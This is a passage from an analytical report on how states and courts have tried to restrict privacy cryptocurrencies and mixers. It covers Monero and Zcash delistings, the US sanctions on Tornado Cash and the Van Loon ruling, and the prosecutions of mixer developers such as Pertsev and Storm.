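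Monero's later price suggests that removal from exchanges did not cripple the coin. EconoTimes quoted it at about $622 on November 3, 2026. It was at $525 by November 26 and fell to $447 after KuCoin's announcement, a loss of 28 percent in just over three weeks. MEXC also closed its Monero market during that period. But $447 is still about 2.8 times the price before Binance's notice in 2024.

Renwick and Gleasure could still be right that delisting can be "an effective tool" for influencing a coin's market performance, since Monero might have risen even further if Binance had kept it. But a regulator wants to reduce laundering, and a lower price does that only if it makes the coin harder to use. Launderers who hold Monero for an hour care less about whether it costs $160 or $450 than about whether the market is deep enough for them to sell a large amount quickly.

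### Where the trading went

KuCoin had the busiest market for Monero. On the day of its delisting notice, 24-hour trading in its main Monero market was about $62.6 million, according to Belov. *KuCoin delists Monero* (Iqbal, 2026) calls KuCoin the coin's last major venue. This is an exaggeration, because Kraken still had a dollar market in Monero that day, which Belov's price chart used. Still, customers in Europe have few large exchanges left that trade Monero.

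Some trade has moved to peer-to-peer services, where buyers and sellers deal directly with each other. The older services were websites with an operator, such as LocalBitcoins, which shut down in 2023, and LocalMonero, which shut down in 2024. Their successors are mostly programs that people run themselves. Kopyciok and colleagues studied several, focusing on RetoSwap, a network that opened in May 2024.

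RetoSwap lets people trade Monero without identity checks. The seller's Monero and a security deposit from each side go into a shared wallet with three keys, held by the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. Any two of them can move the coins. The buyer then has 24 hours to pay the seller outside the program, for instance in bitcoin or by bank transfer. When the seller confirms the payment, the wallet releases the Monero to the buyer and returns the deposits. If the buyer and seller disagree, the arbitrator decides in favor of one of them.

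Peer-to-peer trading replaces an exchange only for small amounts. Kopyciok and colleagues put RetoSwap's trading between Monero and other cryptocurrencies at nearly $2 million for February 2025, and KuCoin handled about 30 times as much in a single day. The comparison is rough, because KuCoin's figure comes from a day of panic selling at a much higher price, and speculators on exchanges often trade the same coins back and forth. RetoSwap is also only part of the peer-to-peer market, and Bisq, an older program, handled more. Still, these figures give no evidence that peer-to-peer trade has made up for the loss of the exchanges.

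Delisting pushed people who wanted privacy toward RetoSwap, a service that could expose them. Kopyciok and colleagues, one of whom works for the tracing company TRM Labs, recorded 344 RetoSwap trades over about two weeks, 66 of them for bitcoin. Each trade leaves a recognizable pattern of three transactions on Monero's ledger, and the program announces completed trades to everyone on its network. By combining this information with Bitcoin's public ledger, the researchers found candidate Bitcoin payments for 50 of the 66 trades, typically just one per trade. Some people may also have trusted substitutes such as XMR1, a token linked to the swap service Wagyu. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that XMR1 had lost 99 percent of its value after a single sale of about $13.5 million.

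Monero's ledger shows that people kept using the coin after most large exchanges dropped it. Kopyciok and colleagues counted 371,206 transactions in 14 days in early 2025, or about 26,500 a day, almost a year after Binance delisted it. The busiest day in 2016 had 4,444. The RetoSwap trades, at three transactions each, make up about 0.3 percent of the 2025 count. These figures don't show whether use rose or fell after the delistings, because they leave out the months just before them. They also don't show how many people were involved, since one person can make many transactions.

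Miners had not abandoned it either. EconoTimes reported that the network's computing power was only 4.9 percent below its record in October 2026, before MEXC and KuCoin left.

### Did lawful users leave while criminals stayed?

The Clipper Chip argument implies that delisting would drive out lawful users while criminals found a way around it.

ShapeShift, a service for swapping one coin for another, kept Monero but began to check its customers' identities in 2018. Customers bought Monero there an average of 316 times a day in the month before the change and 62 times a day in the month after, while sales fell from 136 a day to 47. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) found that Monero and Dash had the largest declines of the eight currencies it covered, while swaps from Zcash into other coins fell by only 29 percent.

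Monero users clearly disliked the checks more than other users did. But those who left were not necessarily all criminals, since people who choose a private coin for lawful reasons are also the most likely to refuse a passport check. The numbers also do not cover where they went.

Darknet markets, illegal online shops that sell mainly drugs, are more informative. When one of the largest, AlphaBay, announced in August 2016 that it would accept Monero, transactions on Monero's ledger rose by more than 80 percent in a day. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) estimated that AlphaBay's customers then spent up to $60,000 a day in Monero. This is a modest sum, but it shows that criminal demand was real.

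After the delistings, some of this demand appears to have moved back to Bitcoin. CoinDesk's *It's Back to Bitcoin for Darknet Markets After Monero's Binance Delisting* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Chainalysis found darknet markets returning to Bitcoin as their main currency. Police can trace Bitcoin, but a drug market needs ordinary customers, and many of them buy their coins on ordinary exchanges. If those exchanges stop selling Monero, a market that accepts only Monero loses customers. Its dealers also find it harder to turn their takings into money they can spend.

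This finding calls for some caution because Chainalysis can hardly see Monero payments, so a market that accepted both Bitcoin and Monero would appear in its data to accept only Bitcoin. Chainalysis could partly avoid this problem by checking which coins each market advertises.

Removing a coin from exchanges is less of an obstacle to ransomware gangs, because a victim under threat will go to some trouble to find the coin the gang demands. CPO Magazine, which covers data protection and security, reported that demands for Monero were increasing, though gangs still overwhelmingly preferred Bitcoin. It also expected better tracing of bitcoins to push more criminals toward privacy coins.

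Tracing drives criminals toward Monero and delisting drives some of them back, so the claim that only lawful users leave is wrong, or at least incomplete. In the decision rule, e, the share of harm that a restriction removes, is probably above zero for darknet markets and close to zero for ransomware.

The removals did harm lawful users, however. KuCoin gave its customers four days before trading stopped and about five weeks to withdraw their coins. After that, it might convert the remaining coins into stablecoins, but it did not guarantee this. Customers who had borrowed against their Monero faced forced sales if they could not offer other collateral. This harm falls on people who kept their coins at a supervised exchange, where the state could see them, and they can avoid it by moving the coins to a private wallet, out of the state's view.

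### Zcash, viewing keys and a fund on the stock exchange

Zcash has fared better than Monero, although the EU definition appears to cover it too. One reason is that an exchange can handle Zcash without using its privacy features. Jason McGee, speaking for the Zcash side, told DL News that Binance had threatened to delist the coin unless it got "an exchange-only address type". Such an address accepts coins only from transparent addresses, so the exchange can always see the sending address. This gave Zcash's developers a way to stay listed that Monero's developers could not easily match because, as Euromoney's *How privacy coins push crypto anonymity to the max* explains, Monero's users cannot switch its privacy off.

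Supporters of privacy coins also point to viewing keys, which could let users keep their finances private from the public and still open them to an official with a good reason. A private wallet has one key for spending coins and another for viewing payments, so an auditor or tax office that receives the viewing key can see the payments but cannot take the money. In Zcash, a full viewing key shows both incoming and outgoing payments. Monero's view keys reliably show only incoming payments.

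Whether viewing keys satisfy regulators depends on what the regulators want to know. A customer's viewing key lets an exchange check that customer's own records. To find out whether the coins were stolen three owners ago, the exchange would also need keys from the earlier owners. Users decide whether to share a key, so those with something to hide will refuse or show an empty wallet. An exchange could require a key from anyone opening an account, but it would still see only the wallets that customers disclose.

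MiCA's exception applies if an exchange can identify a coin's holders and their transaction history, which a viewing key might help it do. The definition in the EU's 2024 regulation has no such exception, so it covers a coin with built-in privacy features even if every customer hands over a key. Binance's demand for a special address suggests that it did not think viewing keys were enough, and exchanges dropped Monero despite its view keys.

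A US exchange-traded fund in Zcash opened in August 2026, giving American investors another way to bet on the coin. They buy shares through a broker who knows who they are, and gain or lose with the price of Zcash. The fund may suit speculators as well as a wallet would, or better, but its investors never hold the coin and so cannot use it for private payments, such as paying a doctor without the neighbors finding out.

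### How well the explanations fit

In early 2024, EU lawmakers were negotiating a ban on privacy coins, even though the two main ones, Monero and Zcash, were worth a fraction of one day's trading on Binance. This counts against the explanation that states tolerated a fringe because it was small. The EU does allow people to hold and spend the coins themselves, which could be read as tolerance of the fringe. But the regulation's preamble does not justify this by saying that most people use traceable coins. Its only condition is that the wallet's supplier has no access to it or control over it.

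The substitution explanation does better on timing. The EU adopted MiCA, which gave ordinary crypto companies a path to a licence, on May 31, 2023, and banned privacy coins from regulated accounts exactly a year later. This sequence supports the complaint by Spagni, Monero's former lead maintainer, that DL News reported. Blockworks' *Empire Newsletter* titled its account of the delistings "Privacy coins sacrificed so crypto could run". But a licence gives lawful users somewhere else to go and also gives the state a company it can threaten, so rules against privacy coins would follow licensing under either the substitution explanation or the reach explanation. The preamble to the EU law mentions the difficulty of tracing transfers but not the availability of other coins, which leans toward reach. The United States also counts against substitution, because Americans have a wide choice of lawful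 coins and funds, yet Kraken could still offer them Monero in November 2026.

What regulators can reach explains well why the bans bind exchanges and banks but not people's own wallets, though it does not explain why the EU wanted a ban. Peer-to-peer programs are a less clear case. Kopyciok and colleagues point out that RetoSwap depends on a few central computers and on arbitrators who hold a key to other people's money, and ask whether an arbitrator is providing a financial service. If regulators decide that arbitrators are, they may be able to reach further than they do now.

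The delistings have been hard to challenge in court because most were private decisions. Customers can sue over lost money, but in those cases there is no government ban for a court to strike down. The EU regulation can be challenged, but its first real test will come only when supervisors enforce it after July 2027. By then most of the exchanges it targets will already have dropped Monero, and a court victory for privacy advocates would not require any of them to relist it.

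The interest explanation has some support in the American treatment of Zcash, since the US government wants to lead in digital assets. But the Zcash fund did not make American investigators' work harder. It offers investors whom brokers have already identified a chance to profit from a privacy coin, and it does not change how available the coin's private payments are.

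## Tornado Cash: sanctions on a privacy tool

Exchanges could drop Monero because they ran their own markets, but no company ran Tornado Cash, a mixer that opened in 2019. When the US Treasury tried to ban it in August 2022, the ban therefore had to cover the software itself, which nobody could switch off. The case shows how far a state can control a tool that has no operator. There is also good data on the mixer's use, because every deposit and withdrawal appears on a public ledger.

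### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments in its own currency, ether (ETH), and runs programs called smart contracts. Each Tornado Cash pool is a smart contract that accepts deposits of a single size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ETH. If people could deposit any amount, an observer could match a deposit of 3.71 ETH with a withdrawal of the same amount a day later.

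To deposit 1 ETH, a user's software generates a long random secret and runs it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The software sends the result, called a commitment, to the pool with the coin, and the pool adds the commitment to its list of deposits. Days or weeks later, the user asks the pool to pay 1 ETH to a new address. The request includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind an unspent commitment on the list without revealing which one. The pool checks the proof automatically and pays.

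The fresh address still needs ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, but sending ether there in advance could reveal the address's owner. Third parties called relayers can instead submit the withdrawal and pay the fee, keeping a small part of the withdrawn ether, perhaps 0.02 ETH. They never hold the rest of the money and cannot see which deposit it came from.

A user's privacy depends on how many people have deposited into the same pool. If 1,000 people have each put in 1 ETH, an observer has one chance in a thousand of guessing who made a given withdrawal, but if only one person has, the observer knows who it was.

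The developers could change the pools until 2020, when they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the appeals court opinion on the sanctions, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). Since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools. People who hold a token called TORN can vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

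### What the Treasury banned

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions for the Treasury, blacklisted Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022, saying that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. OFAC's main concern was the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization that had stolen almost $1 billion in cryptocurrency. North Korea uses such money to pay for weapons. Willett cites an estimate that it sent more than 65 percent of its stolen coins through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019. OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled Tornado Cash.

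The blacklisting covered the project's website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. Three months later, OFAC replaced it with a new one that listed 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer deal with any of them. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, say that OFAC had never before sanctioned a smart contract in which no business holds the customers' money.

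The Lazarus Group was already blacklisted, so the sanctions on Tornado Cash gave it no new legal reason to avoid the service. They could hurt the group only indirectly, by driving away the lawful users whose deposits hid its own or by persuading companies that would handle its transactions to refuse them.

### Who complied

The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. Makers of popular wallets disabled the mixer's interface or put warnings on it, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, a University of Zurich study. GitHub, which hosted the project's code, removed it and then restored it in September 2022, after OFAC clarified that Americans could still interact with the code as long as they did not use the mixer. The developers had also published the website's code, so a person with some skill could run a private copy.

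Many wallets reach Ethereum through companies that pass transactions on to the network. Some of these companies and some large exchanges refused to handle Tornado Cash transactions. A transaction that got past them still had to enter a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders usually assemble the blocks. Other firms called relays (unconnected with Tornado Cash's relayers) pass the blocks to a proposer, which the network picks at random, and the proposer chooses one.

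Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 of the largest builders, who made about 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks. In the first year, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions rose. Then, on August 17, 2023, a federal district court upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders accounting for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including them. Many builders had apparently been unsure whether the sanctions were lawful or applied to them.

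After that, nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions that these builders handled went through one of them, Titan Builder, which made 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks. Titan alone was enough to keep the mixer usable, because a builder with about a tenth of the blocks gets a turn every two minutes on average, so users had to wait only slightly longer. Brownworth and colleagues take the dependence on Titan as a sign of fragility, since little would have been left if it had stopped too. But any builder can include a transaction, so all of them would have to refuse to block it, whereas one refusal stops a payment that has to pass through every company in a chain.

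Proposers choose a block without seeing its contents, but they know who built it and can avoid builders who ignore the sanctions. Some proposers did so throughout, though the two largest, which together proposed 40 percent of blocks, did not. Money doesn't seem to explain this, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid proposers up to 23 percent less in priority fees. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the reasons were philosophical, but their data cannot show motives. Some proposers may not have cared, or may have thought the sanctions did not apply to them. No operator of the roughly 7,500 computers that keep copies of the ledger appears to have tried to reject blocks with Tornado Cash transactions.

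The sanctions therefore made access harder for people using an ordinary wallet and a web browser, but only slightly harder for people who could run the software directly. Monero's removal from exchanges had a similar effect.

### How far use fell

Two studies measured what happened next. Brownworth and colleagues compared average weekly activity on Ethereum before and after the announcement. The Zurich researchers counted every deposit and withdrawal in the official pools on Ethereum and two smaller blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, until three months after the sanctions ended.

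| | Brownworth and colleagues | *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to December 2023 | January 2020 to June 2025 |
| Weekly deposits on Ethereum before the sanctions | 1,184 | More than 3,800 |
| Weekly activity on Ethereum after them | 307 deposits, 341 withdrawals | Low hundreds |
| Fall in transactions | 72% | More than 90% within a month |
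| Fall in new depositors on Ethereum | 76% | More than 90% within a month |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Above its earlier average in every pool size except 100 ETH | Fell by more than two-thirds within 18 months |

The studies agree that use fell sharply in the week of the announcement and stayed low. Where they differ, the Zurich study's own totals support the New York Fed's numbers. An average of 3,800 deposits a week would have produced about half a million deposits before the sanctions, but the Zurich study counted only 201,751 on Ethereum over the whole period. The 3,800 figure was therefore probably a peak, and a fall of about 72 percent is the better estimate for Ethereum.

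The same check works for the money left in the pools. All deposits and withdrawals in a pool are the same size, so the balance is the number of deposits minus the number of withdrawals, multiplied by that size. By the Zurich totals, the Ethereum pools held about 148,000 ETH in June 2025. But the Zurich paper also says that the pools had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of that within 18 months and kept shrinking, which would leave less than half of 148,000 ETH. Brownworth and colleagues, who found that the balances recovered during 2023, seem closer to the truth.

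A large balance means the mixer could still hide people, though less well than the balance suggests. Some of the ether may belong to Americans who were afraid to withdraw it or to people who lost the secrets needed to do so. Having fewer deposits and withdrawals each week also makes them easier to link by timing.

Use also fell on the two smaller blockchains, although they depend less on American companies. On BNB Smart Chain, the smaller pools held up for several weeks before declining. The Zurich researchers suggest the effect spread because big wallets use the same compliance software on every blockchain and because many users move their coins through Ethereum. Neither study had an unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so a general slump in cryptocurrency could explain part of the long decline, though hardly a sudden drop in one particular week.

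Users did not return when the sanctions ended on March 21, 2025. The summary of the Zurich study mentions a partial recovery, but its weekly counts show none on any of the three blockchains. Those counts stop after 13 weeks, when one of the developers, Roman Storm, was still awaiting trial, so a later recovery remains possible. Mixers are also hard to revive because each person who leaves makes the pool less private for the rest, and the first people to return gain little.

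### Did criminals leave too?

Neither study separates criminal deposits from lawful ones, and the fall in total use is weak evidence of how either changed. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering. If a quarter of Tornado Cash's deposits were criminal before the sanctions, that would be 296 of the 1,184 deposits a week. The average afterwards was 307 a week. The fall is therefore compatible with every criminal staying and almost every lawful user leaving.

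That extreme is unlikely, because the sanctions also made the mixer worse for large launderers. A thief with 10,000 ETH must make 100 deposits even in the largest pool, which takes 100 ETH at a time. Those deposits would have equaled about a twelfth of a normal week's deposits before the sanctions and about a third afterwards, so the thief would have stood out more. Both studies found that transaction value fell most in the 100 ETH pool. But rich lawful users also had the most to lose by breaking sanctions, so this decline does not prove that launderers left.

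Some criminals could switch to other mixers. In November 2023 the Treasury sanctioned Sinbad, a mixer that took custody of its customers' coins, and said that the Lazarus Group had been using it to launder stolen money. This suggests displacement, though the group may have used several mixers all along. The Zurich researchers could not trace swaps outside the ledger or private routes between blockchains, and they call the true extent of displacement unknown. The share of harm removed, e in the decision rule, could be anywhere from near zero to substantial.

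### The cost to lawful users

Lawful users lost a privacy tool when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, and some of them sued. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had turned to it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address.

An exchange could have met some of these needs. A donation sent from an exchange account appears on the public ledger under the exchange's address, not the donor's, so strangers learn little, although the exchange knows who paid. This would probably have protected Almeida from hackers reading the ledger. It would not help anyone who distrusts the exchange or fears its records will be stolen.

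Other harms had no such remedy. People with coins in the pools had to ask OFAC for a license to withdraw them. The court also pointed out that anyone can send ether to an address without its owner's consent, so a person could break the law by receiving money from Tornado Cash. The Zurich researchers argue that a narrower measure, such as blacklisting particular addresses and giving lawful users a way to recover their coins, could have spared some of these people. However, thieves can open new addresses for free, so the blacklist would need constant updating.

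### Why the appeals court ruled against the Treasury

Six users, including Almeida and Vitale, argued that OFAC had exceeded its powers. They lost in the district court in August 2023 and appealed. On November 26, 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously ruled for them (Reed Smith, *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*).

The case depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Willett, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property must be something a person can own and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, and North Korea's hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

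The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services of any nature. The district judge had accepted this and compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer that a customer accepts by paying. Willett responded that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, but a pool has no other party to make an agreement with. He also held that the pools are tools, not services, because a service requires human effort.

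The Treasury also argued that the pools resemble a patent because Tornado Cash profits from them. TORN holders could earn fees when users withdrew through a relayer. Willett answered that the fees came from a separate program, a register of relayers that people could still change, and that users could withdraw without it. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since the register would earn nothing without the pools. But his main argument doesn't depend on this answer, because something nobody can own is not property even if someone makes money from it.

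Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such software beyond OFAC's reach and said that Congress would have to change the law. The ruling is also narrow. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many similar projects keep some control over their software, and the reasoning would probably not protect them. This gives developers an awkward incentive to give up all control, because keeping the power to fix a program or shut out thieves may expose them to sanctions. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires some projects to keep their contracts open to amendment.

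The sanctions failed in court, but only after more than two years, when most users had already left.

### Why the government retreated

The Treasury lifted the sanctions less than four months after the ruling and two months after Donald Trump returned to office. Either event could explain the decision. The ruling made a retreat likely, but it did not require the Treasury to lift all the sanctions. It protected only the unchangeable contracts, so the Treasury might have kept sanctions on the relayer register and other parts that people still controlled. The Treasury could also have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

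A later decision makes the two causes easier to tell apart. On October 5, 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals. The first, *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023), would have required banks and exchanges to report transactions linked to mixing abroad, including wallet and internet addresses, and to keep records of the customers involved, according to *Treasury Just Chose Crypto Privacy Over Surveillance* (Daodu, 2026). The second would have required them to verify and report certain transactions with wallets that people hold themselves.

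FinCEN said it withdrew the proposals because of the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda" and because it wanted to make the rules for digital assets fit for purpose. The notice on mixers also cited a 2025 White House report on protecting lawful users' ability to make private transactions, Daodu reports. Limits on FinCEN's reach cannot explain the withdrawal, since the proposals concerned banks and exchanges, which it has regulated for years, and the mixer proposal relied on a different law from the one in Van Loon. The Treasury acknowledged in 2026 that mixers have lawful uses, but those uses were already known in 2022, and North Korea had not stopped stealing cryptocurrency. The main change was that the government gave more weight to privacy and to the industry.

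This supports the interest explanation for the reversal. The tolerance explanation fits both the sanctions and their reversal poorly. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because of who was using it, at a time when it handled about 1,200 deposits a week, a tiny part of the cryptocurrency market. When officials retreated, their published reasons did not include the number of people using traceable alternatives. The withdrawn proposals also covered all foreign mixing and private wallets, a much larger matter, so the retreat is hard to explain as a decision that a mixer with so few users was no longer worth the trouble.

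The retreat also has limits. FinCEN kept its power to act against particular foreign mixers and warned that it might do so. Exchanges must still check their customers and screen payments against the sanctions list. Reed Smith observes that the Fifth Circuit's ruling left prosecutors' powers largely untouched. Nobody can own or shut down the pools, but their developers can still go to prison. The United States and the Netherlands had both charged Tornado Cash developers before the court ruled.

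## Prosecuting the developers of privacy tools

The Treasury could not switch off the Tornado Cash pools, but prosecutors could charge the people who wrote the code. Since 2024, four cases against people who made or ran mixers have ended in five convictions. The defendants differ in how much they could do with their users' money, which is where the law for developers is least settled.

| Defendant | Tool | Power over users' coins | Convicted of | Sentence | Status |
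|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Sterlingov | Bitcoin Fog | Held them | Laundering conspiracy and money transmission offenses | 12.5 years | Lost his appeal |
| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill | Samourai Wallet | Coordinated exchanges between users | Conspiracy to run an illegal money transmitter (guilty pleas) | 5 and 4 years | Rodriguez has petitioned for a pardon |
| Alexey Pertsev | Tornado Cash | None over the pools after 2020 | Money laundering (Netherlands) | 5 years 4 months | Appeal pending |
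| Roman Storm | Tornado Cash | None over the pools after 2020 | Conspiracy to run an illegal money transmitter | None yet | Retrial on two other counts set for April 26, 2027 |

### Two mixers with an operator

Bitcoin Fog took customers' bitcoins and sent back different ones, so it held their money in between. FinCEN's rules plainly cover such a business, so there was no question that its operator transmitted money. L33tz and Baydakova report in *Sterlingov Appeal*, published by The Rage, a news site critical of financial surveillance, that by the government's figures close to $336 million passed through the service, including $78 million related to darknet markets.

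Sterlingov says he was only a customer of Bitcoin Fog and did not run it. Prosecutors relied partly on an IP address used to log in to his account at a currency service and, about a minute apart, to accounts connected with the mixer. Defense experts thought the address probably belonged to a VPN, which many people can share, and an appeal judge asked how often such overlaps happen by chance. The court still upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

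Samourai Wallet was a phone app with two services for hiding payments. Whirlpool arranged for groups of users to exchange bitcoins, and Ricochet added unnecessary transfers between a sender and a recipient. More than 80,000 bitcoins, worth over $2 billion at the time, went through the two services, and the founders earned about $6 million in fees, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025).

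Samourai arranged exchanges between users without holding their coins, so the case against its founders could have tested whether such a service transmits money. It didn't, because both men pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds. Prosecutors had originally charged them with money laundering as well.

The founders' messages would have made a trial difficult for them. Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". Hill recommended Whirlpool on Dread, a darknet forum, to someone who wanted to clean "dirty" bitcoins and never get caught. Rodriguez also urged the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to Samourai, and both founders were disappointed when the hackers chose another mixer.

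The judge ordered them to forfeit $237.8 million, the criminal money that investigators had traced through the service, but accepted about $6.4 million instead, the amount of the fees. Rodriguez then started a public petition for a presidential pardon.

### The Dutch conviction of Pertsev

Pertsev told the district court of Oost-Brabant that he had offered a lawful service, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that its design prevented him from stopping them. The court convicted him in May 2024. The Dutch judiciary summarizes the court's reasoning in English in *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024).

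The court reasoned that Tornado Cash was more than its users' tool, because its pools automatically hide who owns the coins, and hiding the ownership of stolen coins is money laundering. It held the makers responsible for what the software did, since the software worked exactly as they had designed it. The court said that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in".

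The court considered it common knowledge that launderers use mixers. Pertsev had also belonged to chat groups whose members discussed particular thefts and the arrival of stolen ether in the pools, and he had kept improving the tool until his arrest in August 2022. The court concluded that he had accepted the risk that criminals would use it. It found that at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts had passed through the tool, or $2.2 billion on a looser count.

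The Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the pools because nobody could control them, whereas the Dutch court blamed Pertsev for a tool that its makers could not control. The two rulings give developers nearly opposite incentives, since giving up all control over a program makes a developer safer from sanctions but more exposed to prosecution.

A commentary quoted in BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* criticizes the Dutch court for leaving unclear how specific a developer's knowledge must be and whether the developer must have it before committing the acts being punished. This matters for Pertsev because he wrote much of the software before the largest thefts, including the Lazarus Group's hack of the game Axie Infinity. Almost $450 million from that hack went into Tornado Cash's pools in 2022.

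According to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, his appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, criticized the court at a 2026 conference for treating the code itself as the criminal. She said nobody arrests a car manufacturer when someone uses its car as a getaway vehicle. The comparison leaves out the chat groups. A manufacturer would be in more trouble if it knew which gang was buying its cars and kept improving the model that gang liked. Her better argument is that nobody can change the pools, so if their makers answer for whatever the pools do, it is hard to say when that responsibility would end.

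Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. The court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch had not announced a hearing date by the time of the conference. The conference moderator hoped the hearing would take place in 2027.

### What the New York jury decided

US prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate the sanctions on North Korea, and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial and nearly a week of deliberation, the jury convicted him of the unlicensed business conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges.

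The name of the offense, unlicensed money transmitting, is misleading in Storm's case because a license would be no defense. Some branches of section 1960 of the US criminal code do punish operating without a license or registration. But Storm was convicted under section 1960(b)(1)(C), according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). That branch covers transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime, or that is meant to support it.

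The verdict implies that jurors thought Tornado Cash transmitted money and that Storm knew some of it was criminal. The law firm Mayer Brown infers that Storm's claim that he lacked control did not persuade them. It is harder to tell why they split on laundering, since juries give no reasons. Some may have accepted that he knew what criminals were doing but doubted that he had agreed to help them. The two sides had already narrowed the dispute to roughly that question by agreeing that Storm laundered nothing himself, that he learned of the criminal use, and that some people used Tornado Cash lawfully.

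In September 2025, Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all counts. She heard argument on April 9, 2026, but had not ruled by August 25, when she moved the retrial on the two deadlocked counts from the autumn to April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the two deadlocked counts carry up to 40. The Fifth Circuit's ruling does not resolve the sanctions count, because the Lazarus Group was itself under sanctions.

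### Can a developer transmit money he cannot touch?

Prosecutors argue that Tornado Cash was a service and that the pools were only one part of it. It also had a website, software that prepared users' transactions, and relayers, third parties who submit withdrawals for a fee. According to L33tz's *Acquittal For Storm?*, the prosecutor Ban Arad argued by analogy at the April hearing that someone who takes a fee to email another person an instruction to wire criminal money is transmitting money, even though he only wrote an email.

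Arad said Tornado Cash did more than that. Its software gave a depositor's wallet instructions for what to send, and when someone withdrew, a relayer wrote the transaction to the ledger. The founders ran this arrangement for profit and, by the government's account, made more than $12 million. Prosecutors also say that Storm misled a lawyer for the exchange BitMart who had asked for help recovering stolen coins. Storm answered that he could not control the pools, which was true, but in the prosecutors' view he did control "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole".

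The defense replies that only the user moves the user's coins. A depositor signs the transaction in their own wallet, the pool pays whoever supplies a valid proof, and Storm could not take the money or stop it from moving. His lawyer Brian Klein called the website a convenience that people could do without. The defense's argument fits FinCEN's 2019 distinction between companies that hold customers' coins and suppliers of wallet software.

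The prosecution's argument is strongest for a withdrawal through a relayer, because someone other than the user submits the transaction and takes a cut. It is weakest for a person who used the pools directly, without the website or a relayer. Relayers were also independent. The Block reports that Chainalysis worked as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 to earn fees, which is awkward for the government because Chainalysis helped build the case. Arad described relayers as part of the group operating the service. If that is right, the group included Chainalysis, although Chainalysis did not design or improve the mixer.

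A recent appeals court ruling may help the prosecution. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris, 2026) reports that the appeals court covering New York decided that trading bitcoins for cash in person can count as money transmitting. But such a trader holds the customer's money, so the ruling widens the range of businesses the law covers without settling whether a business must control customers' money to be covered.

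### When knowledge becomes guilt

Both sides agree that building a mixer is legal. Failla spent much of the hearing trying to find out when, under the government's theory, Storm's conduct became a crime.

Arad's answer was that every step Storm took to advance the service was criminal. He said Storm didn't have to shut the mixer down, which was impossible anyway, but could have stopped running it. Prosecutors say Storm instead kept maintaining and promoting Tornado Cash, knowing that the Lazarus Group was laundering hundreds of millions of dollars through it, when feasible measures such as a registry of users could have limited the abuse. This is a serious argument because it blames Storm for what he did after he knew about the laundering, not for writing software that others misused.

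Klein called this a negligence case in disguise because it faulted a developer for failing to prevent other people's crimes. He said the developers had taken steps, including a Chainalysis tool for screening addresses, which the government dismissed as window dressing. He also asked when Storm should have left, saying that at most 15 percent of the money in the charged period was illicit and that nobody knows what percentage would oblige a developer to quit.

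Failla did not accept the word "negligence" because the government relied on things Storm had done, but she was also dissatisfied with its account of his actions. Arad argued for the government that lawful deposits help criminals by giving them a crowd to hide in, so any improvement that attracted lawful users also advanced the laundering. Failla answered that Microsoft improves Windows for everyone, including criminals, and told him, "You were doing better before you started talking," according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

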